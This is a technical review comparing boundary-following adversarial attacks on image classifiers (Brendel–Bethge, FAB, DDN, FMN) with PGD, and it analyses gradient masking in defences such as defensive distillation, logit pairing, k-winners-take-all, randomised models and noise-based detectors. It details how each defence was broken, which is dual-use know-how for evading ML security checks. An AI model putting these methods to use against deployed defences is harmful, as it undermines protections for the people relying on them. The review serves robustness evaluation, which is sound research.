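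The size of the trust region hardly mattered. Making it a hundred times larger or smaller than the best value changed the results by less than 15%, while a tenfold change in the Carlini–Wagner attack's learning rate made its results almost 50% worse. This makes the attack easier to use, but it also makes it harder to attribute the attack's success to staying near the boundary. If a hundredfold increase takes the attack further from the boundary, the distance seems to matter little. But the larger values may never have restricted the steps, in which case the test didn't change the distance at all. To tell which, Brendel and colleagues would have had to record the image's distance from the boundary at each step.

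The paper has no ablation that separates the effects of the loss, the starting point and the path, though several simple experiments could have separated them. The researchers could have run PGD with the margin loss, or started the Carlini–Wagner attack from the same misclassified photographs they used for their own attack. They could also have started their own attack from the end point of a Carlini–Wagner run to check whether the distant starting image was necessary.

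### Scale, norm and step rule

Croce and Hein, who designed FAB, tested masking more directly on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss in place of cross-entropy. At an L-infinity distance of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.3% under FAB. Croce and Hein then divided all the network's scores by a million and ran PGD again. Accuracy fell to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size.

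Gradient masking therefore weakened PGD but not FAB. But PGD closed nearly all of the gap without starting any closer to the boundary. The result supports Croce and Hein's argument that an attack should not depend on the scale of the scores, but not the idea that gradients are better near the boundary.

The designers' main comparison uses three networks for each of three datasets. One is trained normally, one is adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, and one is adversarially trained against L2 perturbations. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD and FAB 100 times per image, with about the same number of passes through the network, and measured each network's accuracy at five perturbation sizes. Average accuracy under L-infinity attacks was 46.1% for PGD and 45.5% for FAB. Under L2 it was 44.9% for PGD and 35.6% for FAB, and under L1 it was 49.5% for PGD and 29.5% for FAB.

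The MNIST network trained under L-infinity accounts for a large part of these gaps. Without it, the L2 gap shrinks from 9.4 points to 3.4, and the L1 gap from 20.0 to 11.8. This network illustrates both the strength and the weakness of FAB:

| Norm and distance | PGD, 100 runs | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 5 | 88.2% | 78.3% | 17.6% |
| L2, 2 | 57.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% |
| L-infinity, 0.325 | 64.7% | 86.2% | 81.3% |

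Croce and Hein attribute the L1 and L2 results to gradient masking, which other researchers had suspected in this network. At the same L2 distance, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 64.4% accuracy, even with 40 rounds of binary search and up to 10,000 steps in each. That attack starts from the same point as FAB and uses the same loss, except in how it chooses the wrong class. Restarts can't explain the difference, because a single FAB run already did far better. The difference must therefore come mostly from how FAB chooses its steps, including its repeated returns to the boundary.

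Under L1, however, most of FAB's advantage came from the restarts. A single run did slightly worse than EAD, which left 76.0%. Under L-infinity, FAB did much worse than PGD on the same network, even though it worked near the same boundary and used the same scale-free step rule. A step rule can suit one norm much better than another, so FAB's success under L2 doesn't show that it resists masking in general.

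FAB's L-infinity weakness on this network was unusually large, but PGD also did slightly better on Restricted ImageNet. Average accuracy there was 26.9% under PGD and 27.8% under FAB for L-infinity, and 31.8% under PGD and 33.2% under FAB for L2. FAB did better only for L1.

Croce and Hein also added FAB's features to DeepFool one at a time, using the MNIST network trained under L-infinity. Adding the pull towards the clean image improved DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, removing the pull made the attack worse, and extra restarts made it better. These versions all use the same type of loss and start at or near the clean image. The ablation therefore shows that DeepFool stops too soon and does too little to stay close to the clean image. It doesn't test whether the gradients improve near the boundary.

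### Following the boundary and crossing it

Boundary Projection, which is designed to follow the boundary, and DDN, which repeatedly crosses it, use the same loss and starting point. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks with 20 or 100 gradient computations on three undefended networks. After rounding pixel values to 256 levels, they measured the average L2 distance over the images on which each attack succeeded.

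| Network | DDN, 20 gradients | Boundary Projection, 20 | DDN, 100 gradients | Boundary Projection, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 (82% success) | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.49 (97% success) | 0.21 | 0.30 (97% success) |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1.18 (99% success) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Where the table gives no success rate, the attack succeeded on all the images. For attacks that failed on some images, the averages leave out those images and so look better than they should.

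A limit on how fast DDN's radius can shrink explains the large ImageNet gap after 20 gradients, without involving the boundary. The radius starts at 1 and can shrink by only 5% per step, so after 20 steps it can't be below about 0.40, apart from the effects of clipping and rounding. Boundary Projection's average was already 0.35 by then. With 100 gradients, the limit no longer matters, and Boundary Projection has a moderate lead on ImageNet and a small one on MNIST, while DDN is ahead on CIFAR-10.

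Rounding made a larger difference than the choice between these two attacks. When Boundary Projection rounded its ImageNet images only at the end of a 20-gradient run, its average distance was 1.44. Rounding after every step reduced this to 0.41, because later steps could correct the rounding errors, and also adjusting the step lengths reduced it to 0.35.

On adversarially trained networks, the two attacks were again close after 100 gradients, with distances of 2.12 for DDN and 2.00 for Boundary Projection on MNIST, and 0.87 and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Boundary Projection found a smaller distance than DDN, 0.23 against 0.34. Boundary Projection also beat the Carlini–Wagner attack by a wide margin on ImageNet, but Zhang and colleagues allowed Carlini–Wagner at most 100 steps in total and acknowledge that it usually needs more.

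FMN is a closer match for the Brendel–Bethge attack. Pintor and colleagues tested both on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with 12 runs per image and 1,000 queries per run. They report median distances and count every failure as an infinite distance. These are the untargeted results on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network:

| Norm | Brendel–Bethge, settings chosen per image | FMN, per image | Brendel–Bethge, one setting for all images | FMN, one setting |
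|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8 | 9 | 152 | 33 |
| L1 | 5.81 | 2.95 | 49.83 | 4.18 |
| L2 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| L-infinity | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.336 | 0.357 |

The Brendel–Bethge attack did best under L-infinity and worst under L1, one of the two norms where it had made its largest gains in 2019. Its L0 and L1 versions also did much worse when every image had to use the same setting, so the insensitivity to settings that Brendel and colleagues had reported from tests with L2 and L-infinity doesn't extend to L0 and L1.

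On another robust MNIST network, which Pintor and colleagues label M4, the Brendel–Bethge attack altered a median of 94 pixels, while FMN altered 5. Under L2, the median distances on M4 were 1.61 for Brendel–Bethge, 0.94 for FMN and 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues report no median for the Carlini–Wagner attack, presumably because it failed on at least half of the images.

The M4 result counts against the view that starting from a misclassified point is the best way around bad gradients. Pintor and colleagues suggested that flat regions and noisy gradients near the clean images hindered FMN on this model. If so, they should have hindered DDN too, but DDN did best of all. DDN may have succeeded because the researchers tried starting radii of up to 3, which could have let it leave a flat region in one long step.

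The starting image may still have affected the Brendel–Bethge attack's results. In 2019 the attack started from the closest misclassified image and reached a median L2 distance of 1.15 on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Pintor and colleagues started it from a random image of another class and got 1.34, worse than FMN's 1.23. The two experiments probably also differed in test images, number of steps and code. The L0 result improved from what appears to be 56 pixels in 2019 to 8 in Pintor and colleagues' experiment, so the code or the settings must have changed a good deal.

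FMN's L-infinity results come closest to isolating the effect of the path. FMN used the same loss as the Brendel–Bethge attack and had the benefit of a similar starting point, because each figure uses the better of FMN's two starts. It still did worse on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The gap was wider in the targeted tests, with medians of 0.389 for FMN and 0.355 for the Brendel–Bethge attack.

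Following the boundary might explain this, but so might FMN's step rule. FMN scales the gradient by its L2 length even under L-infinity, where an attack usually does better by changing many pixels by the same amount. Pintor and colleagues note that this scaling makes the updates much smaller under L-infinity and compensate with larger step sizes. Under L2, where the scaling fits the norm, crossing the boundary repeatedly worked as well as following it. FMN's untargeted distances were at least as small as the Brendel–Bethge attack's on all seven networks.

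## Tests on defences known to mask gradients

The designers mostly compared their attacks on networks with little or no known masking. Some defences offer a harder test, because researchers have worked out how they mask gradients and found attacks that break them. If gradients are better near the boundary, a boundary-following attack should break these defences even when an attack that uses the same loss but starts from the clean image fails.

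### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains one network on the labels, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities. Both compute their probabilities with a temperature $T$ above 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At test time the temperature $T$ goes back to 1, so if it was 100 in training, the scores enter the softmax 100 times larger than before. A margin of 1.1 becomes 110, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in single precision. The predicted labels stay the same.

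In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, giving it only the predicted labels, and compared it with a single-step gradient attack. The figures are median squared L2 distances, divided by the number of pixel values.

| Dataset and attack | Standard network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one gradient step | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
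| CIFAR-10, one gradient step | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the Boundary Attack's ordinary L2 distance rose with distillation from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is about 50%, so distillation may have made that network slightly more robust, or the attack may have ended further from the optimum. Either way, adversarial examples exist near the clean images. But the Boundary Attack computes no gradients, so its success can't show that gradients improve near the boundary.

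In a later experiment, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) changed only the loss. Their paper, *Indicators of Attack Failure*, reports running Auto-PGD on 100 images against a distilled network. The network's accuracy was 99% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the difference-of-logits ratio, a margin loss divided by another gap between scores so that their scale cancels. Both attacks worked outwards from the clean images, so the right loss is enough to defeat distillation, and an attacker doesn't need to start at the boundary.

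### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing penalises a network during training if its logits for a clean image differ from those for an adversarial version of it. Its designers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks at an L-infinity distance of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the published model with ordinary PGD, using up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the chosen wrong label. The designers replied that their 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the two figures may come from different networks.

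Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that the defence sometimes made it bumpier and lowered it close to the image. The gradients near the clean image were poor but still usable, so PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network. The designers' evaluation code stopped after 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 already cut accuracy considerably.

The designers also proposed two cheaper variants. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained MNIST networks with all three methods and varied PGD's settings. These are accuracies at an L-infinity distance of 0.3:

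| Training method | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same, best of 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two variants that need less computation gave almost no real protection. Adversarial logit pairing held up about as well as adversarial training on MNIST, though Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether its small gains are real or come from a distorted loss. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs, the accuracy of the designers' own model fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

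The results from 10,000 starts are the best evidence in this group for starting an attack somewhere other than the clean image. For some images, PGD reached an adversarial example only from a good starting point. A misclassified photograph might provide one with much less computation than 10,000 runs of 200 steps, which take up to two million gradients per image. Mosbach and colleagues didn't test this, and in the 2019 comparison the Brendel–Bethge attack did only slightly better than the Carlini–Wagner attack on a logit-pairing network.

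### The adversarially trained MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues did not design their MNIST network to mask gradients, and it may mask them very little under L-infinity. But the designers' comparisons under L2 and L1 showed such large gaps between attacks that some of the attacks must be failing badly.

Thresholding would explain why the masking depends on the norm. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a network can ignore small changes by passing each pixel through a function such as $\max(x - 0.3,\, 0)$, which turns everything below 0.3 into zero. This function has zero slope at a black pixel. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, the zero slope reflects real robustness, because no permitted change to that pixel has any effect. An L2 attacker can instead raise a few black pixels to 0.9, which would change the function's output by 0.6 at each one, but the slope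 at the clean image is still zero and does not reflect this change.

An attack that starts from a different digit would have an advantage here, because some pixels that are black in the clean image are white in the starting image, and the slope at those pixels is 1. This advantage comes from the pixel values and has little to do with the boundary. Once the attack returns a pixel to black, the slope there is zero again, even if the image lies on the boundary. PGD could get the same benefit by starting with enough random noise. Thresholding also can't be the whole explanation, because FAB and DDN start at the clean image and still did far better than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

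The L2 weakness is unsurprising. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists among the known limits of adversarial training that robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to others. Even under L-infinity, an attack's default settings can overstate how robust an adversarially trained network is. For the network that Mosbach and colleagues trained, larger steps and 10,000 starts lowered accuracy under attack by 7 points.

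### k-winners-take-all

Most networks pass the outputs of each layer through a function that sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace it with one that keeps the layer's $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. They chose this function because it isn't continuous. If $k$ is 2 and a layer's outputs are (3, 2.01, 2.00), the third becomes zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, the second becomes zero instead. The next layer suddenly receives a different input, and the scores jump.

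While the same units win in every layer, the network is a linear function of the image. An ordinary network also consists of linear pieces, but they join at the edges, whereas the pieces here are disconnected. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, two inputs that point in sufficiently different directions almost always have different winners. The required width grows like

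$$\frac{n}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{n}{\gamma\beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\gamma$ is the share of units that win, and $\beta$ measures the squared sideways change relative to the squared length of the input. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 46 million units, ignoring an unstated constant. Real layers are much narrower, so the theorem explains the tendency better than it predicts the size of the effect.

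In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted the margin along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps, even within changes of 0.1% to the input. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the next jump.

A small example, constructed for illustration, suggests that this doesn't get better at the boundary. Suppose only the larger of two pixel values is kept, and the margin is $x_1$ if the first pixel is larger and $-x_2$ if the second is. The label changes along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, where the margin jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero. Let the clean image be (0.8, 0.2), and suppose a binary search has ended at (0.5, 0.51), on the misclassified side. The true boundary is 0.007 away from that point. The margin there is −0.51 and its gradient is (0, −1), so the Brendel–Bethge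 attack would estimate that the boundary is 0.51 away, in a direction 45 degrees from the true one.

With steps of at most 0.1 and no momentum, the attack would first darken the second pixel and cross to the correct side at (0.5, 0.41). The gradient there is (1, 0), so it would then darken the first pixel and reach (0.4, 0.41). Over the two steps, its distance from the clean image would grow from 0.431 to 0.452. The gradients are exact at every step, but the direction of the boundary depends on which units tie for the last winning place, and that can't be determined from the slope of the margin. Solely because of its binary search, the attack would still return a better result than one that followed the margin's gradient from the clean image, which would cross at about (0.2, 0.2), 0.6 away.

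Averaging the gradient over nearby points corrects its direction. Half of the points around (0.5, 0.5) have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, −1), so their mean is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the diagonal. Tramèr and colleagues broke the real defence in this way. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the cross-entropy gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image, with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel. Xiao and colleagues had reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

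The attack needed about two million gradients per image, but a version that used fewer gradients still did well. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues measured 35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 28% with the difference-of-logits ratio loss, and 9% under PGD after they averaged over 2,000 points, fixed an implementation error and added steps. Changing the loss helped much less here than it did on distilled networks.

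Tramèr and colleagues add that label-only attacks can match or outperform gradient attacks when a defence masks gradients. The original Boundary Attack may therefore suit this defence better than its gradient-based successor, since a label is still informative on either side of a jump.

### One success for the Brendel–Bethge attack

k-winners-take-all was one of thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study. All thirteen had appeared at major machine-learning conferences, most with some evaluation against adaptive attacks, and the team reduced the claimed robustness of every one. Wieland Brendel was one of the three lead researchers, so they knew the Brendel–Bethge attack well. They used it on one defence.

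That defence, Ensemble Diversity, trains several networks together so that they differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 0.01. PGD with steps three times as large reduced accuracy to 26%. Using 250 of these steps reduced it to 10%, and adding more steps didn't reduce it further. Running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%.

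The team then used the Brendel–Bethge attack because the remaining images seemed hard for PGD. They got starting points by running 20 steps of PGD at a distance of 0.15, fifteen times the permitted limit. Twenty steps of the Brendel–Bethge attack from those points reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions reduced it to 0%.

PGD had stopped improving with more steps, so this is evidence that a boundary-following attack can find adversarial examples that PGD misses. It is weaker evidence about masking, because Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the defence's training objective that should mask gradients, and attributed the original figure to attacks that hadn't converged. PGD also supplied the misclassified starting points, so its gradients can't have been useless. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try PGD with a margin loss or with as many extra runs on the last images. Pintor, Demetrio and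 colleagues later reduced the defence to 0% with Auto-PGD and with 100-step PGD, but at 8/255, about three times the earlier distance.

Other defences in the study fell without any boundary-following. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, at L-infinity distances of about 8/255 unless stated:

| Defence | What hindered the earlier attack | What worked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable logarithms | Removing them, a margin loss, trying every wrong class | 57% | under 5% |
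| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Scores too far apart for cross-entropy | A loss aimed directly at each class's reference point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR, a vote of three networks | Not established | PGD on the networks' average probabilities | 13.5% (at 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Mixup Inference | Averaging finished attacks instead of gradients | PGD through the whole defence | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Ignoring the defence's randomness | Averaging gradients over 40 random draws | 35% | 15% |

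Most of these attacks start at or near the clean image. Their success shows that an attacker could get past the masking without the Brendel–Bethge attack, though it doesn't prove that the Brendel–Bethge attack would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated attack can replace one fitted to the defence. They give AutoAttack, which includes FAB, as an example. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while the fitted attacks succeeded completely.

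They still recommend the Brendel–Bethge attack for variety. Ensemble Diversity's designers had run three close relatives of PGD, and if one of those fails, the others probably will too. An attack that approaches the boundary from the other side is more likely to fail on different images, which is a good reason to include one in an evaluation whether or not gradients are better at the boundary.

### Randomised defences

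A randomised classifier has no fixed boundary. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, draws random values each time it scores an image, and it misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it. At an error rate of 10% per attempt, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one error.

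A minimum-norm attack that counts a single wrong label as success could therefore return the clean image, at distance zero. To get a meaningful distance, the attacker has to define the boundary by the average score or the most frequent label, which takes many queries at each point. Tramèr and colleagues increased the number of random draws from 10 to 100 and aimed PGD at the one part of the score that mattered, which reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

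ME-Net is a defence that deletes random pixels from an image, then reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers tested it with the Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary, and reported that the defence held. Tramèr and colleagues don't accept this as evidence of robustness, because label-only attacks do badly against randomness. This fits the earlier point that randomness changes labels most easily near the boundary.

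Attacking with averaged gradients cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%, and that of an adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone leaves more than 40% accuracy on the same type of network, so adding ME-Net seems to have made the training less effective. The remaining 15% was not necessarily due to masking, because the underlying classifier kept at least 10% accuracy even when the team attacked it without the random step.

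Mixup Inference blends each input with 15 other images and averages the scores. Its designers tested it by running several PGD attacks and averaging the final perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at every step, which brought accuracy to within 1.4 points of the undefended model's 42.5%. The Brendel–Bethge attack would also need to use all the blends at every step, because averaging the end points of several failed runs wouldn't give it the stable margin and normal it needs at each step.

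### Detectors

When a defence includes a detector, the attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The detector often rejects images on the decision boundary.

*The Odds are Odd*, one of the thirteen defences, adds noise to an image and checks how much the scores change. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $i$ another class. The defence rejects the image if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[z_i(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{\text{other class's lead under noise}} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{predicted class's lead without noise}}$$

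is too large, where $\eta$ is the noise. PGD makes the second term suspiciously large because it pushes far into the wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps that term small by stopping close to the boundary, but there a little noise often changes the label, so the first term grows. The same would presumably happen to the Brendel–Bethge attack, which is designed to end on the boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed between these extremes by choosing a clean image of another class and using PGD to match its logits. The defence's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

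Another detector accepts an image only if noise hardly changes its scores and a few gradient steps can change its label. The team attacked it with a method similar to the opening of the Brendel–Bethge attack. They made a confidently misclassified image with 100 steps of PGD, then ran a binary search along the line to the clean image. If the current point was too far from the boundary for the detector, they moved it closer, and if noise affected it too much, they moved it farther away. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections. The attack relied on the misclassified start and the binary search, and the search itself needed no gradients at the boundary.

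Measurements on this defence also show the saturation described earlier. The cross-entropy gradient often has a length of $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident, but its length can reach 1 when the top two classes are almost tied. The length of the margin's gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten. The designers' version of PGD used gradients without normalising them, and at a distance of 0.1 it succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with the margin. Taking the sign of the gradient removes most of this difference.

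A margin loss can work less well than cross-entropy. Deep Neural Rejection adds a class for adversarial inputs, and its scores are almost equal for inputs unlike the training data. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found that Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the difference-of-logits ratio, a margin loss whose denominator becomes tiny when the scores are so close.

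In principle, the Brendel–Bethge attack could follow the edge of the region where the classifier mislabels an image and the detector accepts it. That edge has corners where the classifier's boundary meets the detector's, and a flat estimate of the edge is poor at a corner. The detector would also have to be differentiable.

### Signs of failure in a boundary-following run

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues propose six indicators that an attack has failed for technical reasons. They tested these mainly on PGD-type attacks, and most of the indicators would need changes to apply to a boundary-following run.

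| Indicator | What triggers it | Use in a boundary-following run |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Applies, but at the points the attack visits, not at the clean image |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies strongly over tiny distances | Misleading with a margin loss |
| Silent success | The last image is correctly classified, though an earlier one was not | Applies; the code should return the closest misclassified image |
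| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss still improves in the last ten steps | Applies if distance replaces the loss |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Applies, and is more likely |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on distance | Cannot occur once the attack has a misclassified start |

The second indicator compares the loss $L_0$ at an image with the losses $L_i$ at 100 random points within 0.001 of it:

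$$V = \min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \Big|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

A $V$ of 10% or more counts as a warning. On the decision boundary the margin is zero, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. For the linear two-pixel classifier from earlier, whose gradient is perfect everywhere, $V$ is about 0.1% at the clean image, where the margin is 0.8, but about 95% at a point with a margin of 0.001. A boundary-following attack therefore needs a different check, such as the angle between gradients at neighbouring points. The points have to be far enough apart to cross some jumps, because the check would miss the k-winners-take-all problem if they were all on a single plateau.

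An adversarial image on the decision boundary of a stand-in model is more likely to fail against the defended model, because even a small difference between the two models can restore the correct classification. One defence compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its designers ran DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, on the network without the compression. When they passed the resulting images to the full defence, its accuracy was still 74%. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1% by approximating the gradient of the compression and optimising for confident errors.

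Losing the last indicator matters most, because PGD's failure without a distance limit clearly proves that the attack is stuck. Pintor and colleagues saw this failure in six published robust classifiers, on 2 to 10 of the 10 images they tried for each. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an adversarial image, so it always reports a distance, even if it makes no progress after the binary search. A more informative check is how much the distance shrinks after that search.

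Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs have the same gap, because two of them can't appear with a boundary-following attack, however poor the gradients are. The attack can't fail at unlimited distance, and its success rate has to rise with the distance budget because each image's distance is finite. Comparing it with an attack that doesn't use the model's internals still works, and the Boundary Attack is the natural choice. If the Boundary Attack ends closer to the clean image than the Brendel–Bethge attack does, poor gradients are probably the reason.

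People can also misread the signs of masking. The designers of the error-correcting codes took a falling accuracy curve as evidence against masking, although accuracy was still near 40% at an L-infinity distance of 0.5. At that distance an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier of ten equally common classes can get more than about 10% right.

The noise defence that Popovic and colleagues examined passed all five checks, but their results on a second type of network show how easily masking can go unnoticed. They added the noise to a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked it at 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 27.2% without noise and 31.1% with it. Averaging the gradients over only five draws of the noise reduced the noisy network's accuracy to 25.9%, so the gain had come from masking. In a one-step attack with the same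 averaging, however, the noisy network still seemed more robust, with 41.6% accuracy compared with 40.0% without noise.

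## Independent benchmarks under equal query budgets

The comparisons so far used different networks, budgets and code, and most came from people presenting a new attack. AttackBench tests attacks under the same conditions, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection of the attacks on four ImageNet networks. The team includes designers of DDN, FMN and σ-zero, which ranked first among the L0 attacks, but nobody who designed the Brendel–Bethge attack or FAB.

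### The optimality score

Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, C1 is undefended, C2 has a provable defence, C3 uses a variant of adversarial training that also calibrates the network's confidence, C4 uses k-winners-take-all, and C5 is adversarially trained with data augmentation. Of the four ImageNet networks, one is undefended and three are adversarially trained. The tests use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

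A wrapper around each network counts the passes. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example the attack has tried, even if the attack's own code would return a worse one. Almost all the attacks run with their default settings. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD must split the 2,000 passes among ten runs at different distances.

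To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare it with an imaginary best attack, which finds the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let $\rho(0)$ be the network's accuracy on clean images, and $\varepsilon_0$ the distance at which the best attack has fooled the network on every image. If $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the same area for the best attack, the optimality score is

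$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

A score of 1, or 100%, means that the attack matched the best known distance on every image. For a small example, take four images that a network classifies correctly and two attacks that each fail on one of them:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
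| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | fails |
| Attack B | fails | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.4, and the area under each curve equals the average distance, with failures counted as 0.4. The areas are 0.25 for the best attack, 0.275 for A and 0.325 for B. Attack A therefore scores $(0.4-0.275)/(0.4-0.25)$, or 83%, and B scores 50%, although B matched the best distance on three images and A on only two. B scored lower because it failed on the image that was easiest to fool, where a failure reduces the score most, while A's failure on the hardest image did not affect its score.

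The score is relative to the other attacks. If a defence hinders all 102 implementations, the best of them still scores close to 100%, no matter how much larger its perturbations are than the smallest that would work.

The published scores also look wrong for attacks that mostly failed. Under L2 and L-infinity, one library's version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass on each CIFAR-10 network. It can't have altered the images usefully, and the formula should give it a score of zero, but the tables list scores between 56% and 71%. Success rates and pass counts are therefore better evidence than the score for attacks that often failed.

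### Why the Brendel–Bethge attack did so badly

On CIFAR-10, the version of the Brendel–Bethge attack in Foolbox is among the five worst results under L1, L2 and L-infinity. It succeeded on 38%, 38.3% and 42.9% of images, with no limit on distance, and its optimality was 38%, 30.9% and 32%. (The L1 optimality appears to be the success rate entered twice, since the scores for the five networks average 23.8%.)

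An attack that starts from a misclassified image should never fail when the allowed distance is unlimited. The L2 results for each network suggest what happened. The second column comes from the version of Auto-PGD that took no gradient steps, so it presumably gives the share of clean images each network already misclassifies.

| Network | Success without any gradient step | Brendel–Bethge success | Forward passes | Backward passes |
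|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, undefended | 5.2% | 5.4% | 634 | 0 |
| C2, provable defence | 61.0% | 61.1% | 637 | 0 |
| C3, calibrated adversarial training | 10.1% | 81.6% | 571 | 178 |
| C4, k-winners-take-all | 34.5% | 34.6% | 630 | 0 |
| C5, adversarial training | 7.6% | 8.6% | 646 | 2 |

On four of the five networks, almost all of the attack's counted successes were images that the network already misclassified. The attack computed almost no gradients on these networks, so the results don't show how good gradients are near the boundary. It stopped after about a third of the 2,000 passes, so it did not run out.

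The most likely cause is the search for a starting image. The default noise search can fail, according to *brendel bethge attack*. Brendel and colleagues used real images in 2019, which always provide a start if the network labels at least one of them differently. Foolbox has a method that blends an image with random noise until the network misclassifies it. This kind of search needs many forward passes and no backward passes, which fits the counts in the table.

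Noise alone probably didn't fail on 95% of the images, though. Even if a network labels all such noise "frog", the noise is a valid start for every image that isn't a frog, which is nine tenths of CIFAR-10. But Cinà and colleagues report that the original code crashes unless every image in a batch has a misclassified start, and they ran CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. If each image had even a 1% chance of failing to get a start, only about 28% of batches would run without crashing. If all the frogs failed, practically none would. A few images without a start could therefore have stopped the attack on all the others in their batches. Cinà and colleagues don't say how they handled the crash, so this is only a guess, but it would explain why the attack failed on nearly every image for four networks.

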